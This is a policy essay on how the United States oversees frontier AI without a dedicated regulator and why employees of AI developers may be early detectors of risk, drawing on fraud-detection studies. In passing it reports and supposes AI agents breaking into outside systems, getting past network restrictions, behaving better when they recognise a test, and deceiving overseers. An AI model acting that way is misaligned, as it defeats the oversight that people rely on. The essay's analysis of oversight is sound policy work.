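# AI employees as early detectors of risk where the United States has no dedicated AI regulator

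## Who oversees AI in the United States, and what no agency oversees

No federal agency in the United States has the job of keeping advanced artificial intelligence safe. Aviation has the Federal Aviation Administration and nuclear power has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, each with its own statutes, inspectors and rulebook. The companies that train the most capable AI models deal instead with agencies that Congress set up for other purposes, a handful of state laws, and their own promises. A federal official who wants to know whether a model in testing has started to behave dangerously will usually have to ask the company. The people who build and test the model may already know, but whether they can usefully tell anyone depends partly on whether anyone has the power to act on what they say.

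A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone inside or outside it. Some of these reports are protected disclosures, meaning the law forbids the employer from punishing the worker for making them. Such punishment, known legally as retaliation, includes dismissal and demotion. At AI companies it can also include the loss of equity, which may be worth more than years of salary.

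A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators tend to define the term by the computing power used in training, sometimes with a revenue test as well. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release, for example to write code or help train its successor. Most federal powers depend on a sale, a public statement or a shipment abroad, and internal deployment need not involve any of them.

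### Agencies that reach AI through another subject

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest to being a general AI regulator in the United States. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive commercial practices, so the FTC can act when an AI company misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices, such as by falsely claiming that outside experts had tested a chatbot. Under section 6(b), it can also order companies to file written reports on their business before anyone is hurt, even where it suspects no violation. In September 2025 it used that power to find out how seven companies with companion chatbots measured harm to children. But a 6(b) order is a one-off request that someone at the FTC has to think of sending, and developers are not required to tell the FTC when a model misbehaves.

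The deception power also covers only what a company has told people, so it does not reach a developer that has never said anything about how it monitors its models in training. Section 5 forbids unfair practices too, meaning those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC has used that language for years against companies with careless data security, and one could reasonably argue that it covers careless containment of an AI agent. But the FTC would have to show that a model was likely to injure consumers who may never have used it, and it generally cannot obtain civil penalties for a first violation of section 5.

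The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors. Its main antifraud rule covers false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, and it applies to both private and listed companies. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Listed companies, unlike private ones, must also file regular reports and disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had filed confidentially for a stock market listing by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, and a listing would bring these reporting duties. SEC staff can subpoena documents once they open a formal investigation, but they cannot order a company to make its model safer. A developer could comply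 with securities law by describing a serious danger candidly in its filings, without doing anything to reduce it.

Whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees a piece of software depends on its intended use. Software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a medical device. The FDA reviews evidence on riskier devices before sale and can inspect their manufacturers, who must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, normally within 30 days. These rules do not cover a general-purpose model that its developer does not market for medicine, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Other sector regulators have similar limits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required crash reports from companies with automated driving systems since 2021, but its oversight is limited to vehicle safety.

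The most forceful federal action against a frontier model so far came through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US company had warned senior officials that researchers could get round the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to press reports cited in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, The Straits Times reported, but he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody late that day, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable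 and Mythos AI models*. A senior official later blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerability, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

The government can therefore stop a model in an evening, but the law it used governs foreign access to technology. Under that law, BIS has authority over exports, re-exports and transfers, including the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Commerce had never before treated access to a model as an export, and lawyers writing for Mondaq call this interpretation novel. The government also did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so its reasoning is hard to test.

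Because Anthropic employs foreign nationals, the letter also applied to use inside the company. A second letter, on June 26, exempted those employees and a set of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This was a rare case of a federal agency restricting internal deployment, but the restriction depended on the users' nationality. A developer whose staff were all citizens or permanent residents could have kept running the same model internally, with the same flaw, without asking for permission.

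The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can demand information from a company that applies for a licence, but it has no standing right to be told about alarming test results. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, and in September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to collect such information every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. BIS never finalised the rule.

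### Testing by agreement

One federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines frontier models before their public release. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk.

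By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. Experts from other agencies take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. The testing is serious and probably gives the government a better view of the leading models than critics of the voluntary approach acknowledge.

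CAISI's work depends on companies' consent. It cannot require a company to submit a model, delay its release, repair it or pay a fine. NIST describes the result as "voluntary product improvements". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. An evaluator at CAISI who finds something frightening can tell the developer and colleagues in government, but any further action is up to whoever has a legal power that happens to apply.

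Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, extends the same approach. It calls for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Under Section 3(c), the framework cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026).

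The Congressional Research Service sees gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. The wording also seems to leave two other gaps. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet a cyber benchmark. Because the 30 days come before a planned release, a model that its developer keeps for internal use might never be reviewed.

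### What a nuclear engineer has that an AI engineer lacks

Suppose an engineer at a nuclear plant finds that a backup cooling pump keeps failing its tests, and that managers want to restart the reactor anyway. Suppose another engineer, at a frontier AI developer, finds that AI agents in an internal test keep getting past their network restrictions, and that managers want to stay on schedule. Neither danger has hurt anyone yet. The first engineer can report the problem to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the United States has no dedicated AI regulator for the second to contact.

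| | Engineer at a nuclear plant | Engineer at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work at the plant | No federal inspectors; CAISI tests what the company agrees to submit |
| Mandatory reports | The operator must notify the Commission of listed events, some within one hour, and follow up in writing | No general federal duty; California requires reports of critical safety incidents |
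| Office for allegations | The Commission has staff who log and assess safety concerns and reply to the person who raised them | No federal office with AI safety as its subject |
| Enforcement | The Commission can fine the operator, or change, suspend or revoke its licence | Only where another body of law applies, such as consumer protection or export control |
| Anti-retaliation statute | Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 | No federal statute specific to AI; general and state laws cover some reports |

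The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power comes mainly from licensing. A utility may not run a reactor without the Commission's permission, so the Commission can attach conditions to that permission and withdraw it. Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 also requires directors and responsible officers to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. If managers know about such a defect in a pump and don't report it, they may be breaking the law, which would give an engineer a violation to report long before an accident. By contrast, a frontier AI developer needs no federal licence to train a model or use it internally.

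Each row of the table depends on the others. The anti-retaliation statute alone might save the AI engineer's job, but the agency receiving the report would have no inspectors to send and no authority to issue orders. Debate about AI whistleblowers often concentrates on the anti-retaliation row because it is the easiest one to legislate.

The comparison with nuclear regulation is imperfect, partly because nuclear inspectors also miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the top of the reactor vessel, after years of warning signs and with federal inspectors assigned to the site. Particular deadlines in the nuclear rules may also change, since Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025 to rewrite much of its rulebook. The deeper difference is that an AI inspector would have much less to check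 against. A pump can be tested against its rated flow, but there is no agreed measure of how likely an AI system is to escape its controls.

California law covers some of what federal agencies do not. Under SB 53, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it within 24 hours to an authority that can respond. The larger developers must also send the office periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The statute defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The office therefore has a clearer legal claim to information about internal deployment than any federal body, but it has no inspectors at the laboratories and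 cannot license models.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Pressure for federal action grew over the summer of 2026, as AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including government websites. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. On September 29, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

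The companies committed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They are to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to check it again. A committee of independent directors is to receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed. The government appoints no auditor and sets no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

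The accord is sensible in principle, and it covers training as well as release, which most federal law does not. But reports made under it go no further than the company's own board. If the directors decide to accept a risk, the accord gives no official a right to know that they did. The accord may also have a legal effect that its signatories did not advertise, because a company that falsely claims in public to follow it could face a deception case from the FTC, or a fraud case from the SEC if investors relied on the claim. An employee who knew the claim was false could then report it to an agency able to act on it.

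Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the FTC chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government's role should be, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). If the count began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. The group will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and failures and how the government might use its existing authorities to respond better, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

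According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the announcement gave the Force no authority, and nothing published in the following days gave it a role in enforcing the accord. A president can tell officials to coordinate, but only Congress can grant the power to subpoena a company, fine it or license its products. The members keep their own agencies' powers, so the FTC chairman can still open an FTC investigation, but a letter from the Force itself would only be a request.

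### Whether existing law is enough

In Executive Order 14409, Trump credits the country's lead in AI to its talent and to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and Clayton has argued that falling behind other countries would increase the danger. Defenders of the administration's position can also point to existing tools. In the same order, Trump directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and the letter to Anthropic took two powerful models off the market without any AI statute.

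Critics of new regulation also worry about who would run it. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece in the newsletter amuse on X, compares a system of licensed AI assessors to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months to get. Established companies can wait that long, but a new laboratory may run out of money. The writer adds that OpenAI's lobbyists support regulatory provisions in the leading federal bill. That support is a fair reason to read the provisions closely, though it does not show that they are bad.

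Existing law has proved strong enough to stop an AI model but poorly suited to deciding which models to stop. In June, just after receiving an unpublished order with no reasons in it, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It said that applying the standard used against it to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

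Some dangerous conduct is entirely lawful. Suppose a developer uses a new model to write its own training code, under monitoring that its safety staff consider far too weak. The developer has made no false claims to consumers, misled no investors, given no foreign nationals access and made no medical claims. None of the agencies described above has grounds to act, and if the safety staff are right, an accident may be the first event that gives one of them jurisdiction. The example is plausible. According to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

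Self-policing had some effect in that case, since OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25, but only after its agents had reached government websites. Existing law and company promises look reasonably good at responding to harm once it is public. The case for a dedicated regulator is strongest before that, when the only evidence is a test result and an employee's concern. How much weight this argument deserves depends on how bad one thinks the first serious accident could be.

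### State law and the plans in Congress

States have written most of the binding rules aimed at frontier developers, and the Trump administration has tried to stop them. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers onerous. The order could not cancel those laws, because only an act of Congress or another valid federal rule that conflicts with a state law can override, or preempt, it. The Justice Department also joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California still passed two laws in September 2026 that set up state systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors.

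Supporters of preemption say that a company should not need fifty legal opinions to ship one product. Opponents fear that Congress will remove the state duties and replace them with weaker ones or none. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to reconcile the two sides in a June 2026 discussion draft. It would impose a three-year suspension of state laws on how developers build models but leave states free to regulate how people use them, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. Trahan's office said that the bill would make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal matters.

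The bill would fill several of the gaps in the AI engineer's column. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and undergo an annual independent audit of whether they follow it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plan itself was adequate, including for internal use. The Commerce Department would license these organisations through a new under secretary for AI security. amuse on X describes these provisions in some detail and credits the sponsors for them, despite its complaints. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the bill text quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And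 Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The word "imminent" limits when the secretary can use the emergency power. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that champions independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is close. An employee's warning will often be about such gaps, like thin monitoring or tests that miss something. Under the emergency power as drafted, the secretary could agree fully with such a warning and still have no ground for an order.

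By December 2026, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes, according to reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal law. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

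Other members want the government to do more of the oversight itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, favours mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced development until Congress creates a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency with mandatory breach reporting. Representative Ted Lieu's plan would intervene later than most of the others, letting the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Crowell & Moring expect frontier safety to be a priority in the new Congress but consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

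The midterm elections of November 3 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. A binding law before 2029 therefore needs either his signature or a substantial number of Republican votes. Congress is also divided over how to organize its own oversight, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI because it would cut into their jurisdictions.

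## Why employees may detect risks first: the argument and evidence from other industries

A binding federal law is in doubt until at least 2029, so outsiders who want early warning of a danger at a frontier developer depend on the company or its employees. Advocates of whistleblower protection often conclude that employees are the best early warning the country has. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) goes further and suggests that the public may have nobody else to rely on as federal oversight shrinks. In January 2025 the New Jersey Assembly passed a resolution that calls AI employees "among the few individuals capable of holding the companies accountable" when government oversight is absent.

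Employees very likely know first about some of the most serious AI risks. It is much less certain whether they are the first to tell anyone, or whether they tell anyone at all, and most of the numerical evidence on this question comes from accounting fraud.

### The information gap

Developers find out what a model can do while training and testing it, often weeks or months before customers use it. During that time, staff may learn that the model gives useful help with making a pathogen, or that it behaves better when it seems to recognise a test. If the company is already using the model internally, the danger exists before release. Other risks appear only after release. A companion chatbot might pass every test and still harm lonely teenagers over months of use, and their parents would probably notice before its engineers did. The argument for employees as early detectors therefore applies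 only to dangers that are visible inside the company before outside it.

Outsiders learn about those dangers from what the company publishes or lets them see. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a government would need to know, including plans for coming training runs, the results of internal safety tests, evidence that a model can deceive people or help with cyberattacks, and near misses, meaning failures that could have caused harm but didn't. Developers have nearly all of this information first. The AI Incident Database, a public record, held more than 2,000 reports when the paper was written, but these concerned tangible harms from systems already in use, not near misses inside laboratories, however serious.

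Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found the same gap. They describe the industry as systemically opaque in key areas and say outsiders lack information on subjects including safety practices and testing before release. Disclosure alone might not close the gap. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, point out that government agencies have few staff with the technical training to interpret what they receive, and that understanding a particular system's risks often takes long familiarity with it. Their observation is hard to dispute, though they write as advocates of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025 that would protect AI workers who report dangers, security lapses or violations.

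California, the SEC and the FTC can each compel a company to reveal some of what it has not disclosed, although advocates usually say that no agency can. But the federal powers work best when officials already know what to ask for. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that agencies use whistleblowers' information as "a roadmap for discovery". An employee who can name the test, the date and the file helps officials use those powers by showing them what to request.

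The argument predates today's frontier models. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal applied it to biased algorithms, arguing that because companies treat their code as a trade secret and legislators are reluctant to act, the law should look to insiders for some of the accountability that the state does not provide.

Workers therefore hold the earliest evidence, but only of what somebody has measured or noticed. Wilson and colleagues expect AI systems to outgrow human oversight, after which the people who train them may no longer reliably detect deceptive behaviour. If that happens, the employees' head start will shrink just when it matters most. An engineer could still usefully report that monitoring was limited, but not what the model had done in the meantime.

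### Who else might notice

Employees detect risks first only if nobody else is better placed to notice them. The main alternatives differ in what they can see before release and in who controls that access.

| Detector | What they can see before release | Who controls the view | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Test results, logs and internal discussion, mostly from their own team | Managers, through access rights | Other teams' work |
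| Embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside the company) | Models in training and internal use, as far as the agreement allows | The company, by contract | Decisions in meetings they do not attend |
| Auditors | Records and procedures for the period under audit | The company, within the agreed scope | Changes since the last audit |
| Officials who receive mandatory incident reports | Events that fit the legal definition | The company, which classifies the event | Warnings and near misses below the threshold |
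| Users and outside researchers | Usually nothing | The company, when it decides what to release | Internal deployment |
| Journalists | Whatever their sources tell them | The sources | Anything no source will discuss |

Embedded evaluators are the strongest alternative to employees as early detectors of risk. A good one would see much of what a safety engineer sees, with outside experience for comparison and no stake in the company's share price. Their value depends largely on whether their contract lets them take a serious finding to the government without the company's approval. If it does, they will be better early detectors than employees in most respects. If they may speak only to the company, they add expertise but no new way for findings to get outside it, and the company can decline to renew the agreement.

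Most other ways of detecting risk also rely on employees in some way. Before a company files an incident report, an employee must recognise the incident and pass it up, and if managers then decide that it doesn't count, an employee may be the only person who can reveal that decision. Auditors interview staff and read what they have written. Journalists who cover AI companies need sources inside them. It therefore makes little sense to choose between these detectors. Bommasani and colleagues recommend whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation together, with a separate system for reporting harms after release.

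### How many people have to know

Suppose that *n* people know of a danger and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it to someone who could act. The chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one report is about 64% when 20 people know and about 23% when 5 do.

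When many people know a secret, it can easily get out even if each of them is unlikely to report it. If twenty people each have an independent 5% chance of reporting a problem, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With only five people, each would need about an 18.5% chance of reporting to reach the same 64%. A company can therefore suppress bad news by telling fewer people. It may also restrict access for good reasons, such as stopping a foreign government from stealing its models, but this has the same effect on reporting.

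Compartmentalised work (giving each team only the information it needs) reduces *n* and can also leave nobody aware of the whole problem. Suppose ten people know that a model can get past its network restrictions, and ten others know that the company has switched off the monitoring that would catch it. Neither fact is very alarming alone. To learn of the danger, an outsider needs at least one report from each group. If each person again has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of that is about 16%, and someone then has to connect the two reports. Wilson and colleagues describe something like this at Boeing, where several employees had each seen safety hazards but did not know about one another. None of them could give a full account of what was going wrong, which Wilson and colleagues believe made it easier for the company to dismiss them individually.

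Employees' decisions to speak up are not independent when they share the same fear. If managers have just dismissed someone for speaking up, all twenty people become more cautious at once. Suppose that *p* is 10% in half of companies, and that fear reduces it to zero in the other half. The average is still 5%, but the chance of a report from a group of twenty falls from 64% to about 44%, because a larger group no longer helps in half of the companies. For a group of five, the chance falls only from 23% to 20%. In the extreme case, where everybody speaks or nobody does, the chance is 5% for a group of any size.

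In a large group, each member can also reasonably expect somebody else to report the problem. If that expectation cuts each person's chance of reporting, *p*, to 2%, the chance that at least one of twenty people reports is only 33%. Employees' influence on each other can also make reports more likely. Wilson and colleagues note that ten more Boeing employees went public after the death of Joshua Dean, one of the company's whistleblowers. But someone has to go first, and the formula gives the chance that anyone does.

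### What studies of fraud found

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) is the most careful attempt to identify who first exposes fraud. The researchers started with shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They excluded suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 cases. Nearly all had settled without any admission, so these are strictly alleged frauds. For each case, the researchers and an assistant went through around 800 news articles to identify who had started the scandal, and this was often not the person the press made famous. They credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee most people remember as its whistleblower.

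About 30% of the frauds came out through the company's own governance, typically after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the 152 that someone else exposed, employees accounted for 17%, the largest share of any group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5%, journalists and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10.5% and the SEC for 7%. Other groups still exposed five out of six of these frauds. The 17% may be a little low because, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge, some of the journalists could have had a secret tip from an employee.

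They also tested whether inside information makes the difference, and found that people with access to it were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud than people without it. When the researchers gave more weight to the frauds with the largest fines and settlements, that advantage was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and the media's share rose to almost a quarter, probably because a huge fraud justifies a longer investigation. This is mildly encouraging for the hope that outsiders would catch the worst AI dangers, but a reporter investigating a listed company can study years of published accounts, and has nothing comparable for a training run.

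Money seems to have mattered a lot. When a company defrauds the US government, a private person can bring a qui tam suit on the government's behalf and receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Such suits are much more common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample and 14% of those in other industries. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues checked whether healthcare companies had flatter hierarchies or whether staff in regulated industries were more willing to speak. They also found no sign of extra frivolous suits. But employees blew the whistle in only 27 cases in the whole sample, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

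After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which included protections for employees of listed companies who report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this brought more employees forward, a result that should worry advocates of legal protection more than it seems to. Over the same period, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, after new professional standards and the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given auditors strong reasons to look. The study covers only a short period after the law passed, and employees may need years to trust a new law. They had reason to be wary, since 82% of whistleblowers whose names were public said they had lost the job, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

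The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members each to describe the largest fraud case they have recently investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common means of detection. Employees provided 55% of the tips, which suggests that their tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases. External auditors found at most 3% of the frauds.

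Employees were the most common detectors of fraud in the ACFE's data, but not the quickest. Frauds revealed by a tip had typically run for 12 months, compared with 18 months for those found by external audits, 7 for automated transaction monitoring and 6 for surveillance. The comparison is rough, because monitoring may catch mainly the kinds of fraud that are easy to spot, but it is evidence against any general claim that people detect problems before systems do. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be software that monitors a model's behavior and alerts employees. The software might well detect a problem first, but outsiders would still need an employee to tell them about it.

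Luskin writes that whistleblowers' tips accounted for around 70% of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. Because this is a share of dollars, and comes from a system that pays people to come forward, it doesn't show what share of frauds whistleblowers detect.

Agencies often hear about a problem well after the company does. The SEC pays awards to people whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In several annual reports in the 2010s, the SEC said that roughly 80% of the award recipients who had worked for the company in question had first raised the problem internally or knew that their superiors were aware of it. Because their tips succeeded, these people may have been unusually conscientious, but the figure still suggests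 that many whistleblowers do not go straight to the authorities. Similarly, in the ACFE's data, whistleblowers who did not use a formal hotline or similar channel most often went to their direct supervisor (32%).

None of this shows that companies behave better when their employees can earn a reward for reporting them. Dyck and colleagues say they cannot measure frauds that never took place. The accounting researchers Philip Berger and Heemin Lee later tested for deterrence by comparing companies that became exposed to paid whistleblowers when Congress created the SEC's programme in 2010 with companies that already faced something similar under state law. They estimated that accounting fraud became less likely at the newly exposed companies. This is reasonable evidence that executives respond to the risk of a tip, at least where the tip can lead to a penalty.

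### Whether the findings carry over to AI

Dyck and colleagues and the ACFE counted only frauds that somebody caught, so the 17% does not show how many other frauds employees knew about but did not report. The relevant figure for AI is the share of serious dangers that an employee reports in time to prevent harm, and studies of detected fraud cannot provide it.

Fraud is also easier to establish than danger. An investigator can compare an invoice with what is in the warehouse. A warning that a company's monitoring would miss too many escape attempts is a judgement about something that has not happened, and two competent engineers can disagree about it after seeing the same test results. A fraud whistleblower usually reveals a hidden fact, whereas managers at an AI company may already know every fact in the warning and weigh them differently. An employee who takes the warning outside the company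 is then reporting a disagreement, which could still be very useful to a regulator but is much harder to act on.

The finding about rewards applies least well to AI. A whistleblower who brings a qui tam suit receives a share of the money the government recovers. If an employee's warning stops a dangerous model from causing an accident, there is no money to recover, and in many cases the company will have broken no law. Congress could set up a fund with fixed payments for useful safety warnings, but officials would have to decide which warnings had prevented harm. I see no easy way to do that, and the fraud programmes avoid the problem by paying only after a penalty.

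Dyck and colleagues concluded that detecting fraud "takes a village", meaning that it depends on many different groups, and fewer groups are in a position to expose AI dangers. Industry regulators exposed 13% of the frauds in their sample, but frontier AI has no such regulator. Short sellers exposed another 14.5%, but they can only bet against listed companies, and they would gain from revealing a hidden danger only if it threatened the share price. With those groups missing or weak, employees would probably account for a larger proportion of the AI dangers exposed, but the total number exposed would be likely to fall.

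The ACFE's cases have a different limitation. They are all frauds against the employer, such as a purchasing manager taking kickbacks. A company wants to know if someone is stealing from it, so the supervisor who receives the tip is usually on the whistleblower's side. A supervisor may be less receptive to a warning that the company itself is moving too fast, because they may have helped set the schedule.

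The argument that employees know first is probably stronger for AI than for fraud. People who commit fraud hide it from their colleagues, whereas safety results tend to circulate among the researchers who need them, so *n* may be larger. Frontier developers also hire people specifically to look for dangers, while most employees who discover a fraud come across it in the course of other work. However, there is less reason to expect AI employees to tell someone outside the company, because they have less to gain, their legal position is less certain, and it is harder to say whom they should tell.

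Safety cases from other industries are closer to AI than accounting fraud is. Dyck and colleagues mention an employee at Northeast Utilities who ran into misconduct by management while trying to maintain safety standards, and the Boeing employees were worried about aircraft. These individual cases show that workers can spot a physical danger early, but not how often they do or how often they are wrong.

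### False alarms, partial knowledge and motives

The arithmetic that makes a report likely when there is a real danger also makes one likely when there isn't. If each of a company's 1,000 employees has a one-in-a-thousand chance in a given year of raising the alarm about something harmless, the company will produce at least one false alarm in about 63% of years. That is almost the same as the chance of a report when twenty people know of a real danger and *p* is 5%. An official who hears only that someone at the company is worried therefore learns very little, and has to judge the report mainly by the evidence that comes with it.

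The number of reports can also be a problem. Two people sent the SEC about 14,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, while everyone else combined sent about 11,000, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*. *SEC annual report confirms decline in whistleblower award payments* puts the following year's total at about 27,000. The SEC has an office to sort through these tips. AI safety has no federal equivalent, so an important report could go unnoticed in a badly designed reporting system.

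Defenders of whistleblowing argue that checking a false alarm usually does far less harm than missing a disaster. This is often right, but it depends on what happens during the check. An official can read a test log in an afternoon. Halting a useful model for two months because of a mistaken warning could cost a company a great deal of money and delay whatever good the model would have done. It is therefore sensible to make inquiries easy to start, but to require much better evidence before ordering anyone to stop.

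Partial knowledge causes a subtler kind of error. An engineer may correctly report that a monitoring tool keeps failing but wrongly conclude that this is dangerous, because she doesn't know that another team has installed a second tool that works. Dividing work between teams can also hide a real danger from employees who would otherwise have reported it. Whoever receives the report needs the power to ask the company for the missing information. Without that power, an official cannot confirm the danger or clear the company, and the engineer's report achieves nothing despite the risk she took in making it.

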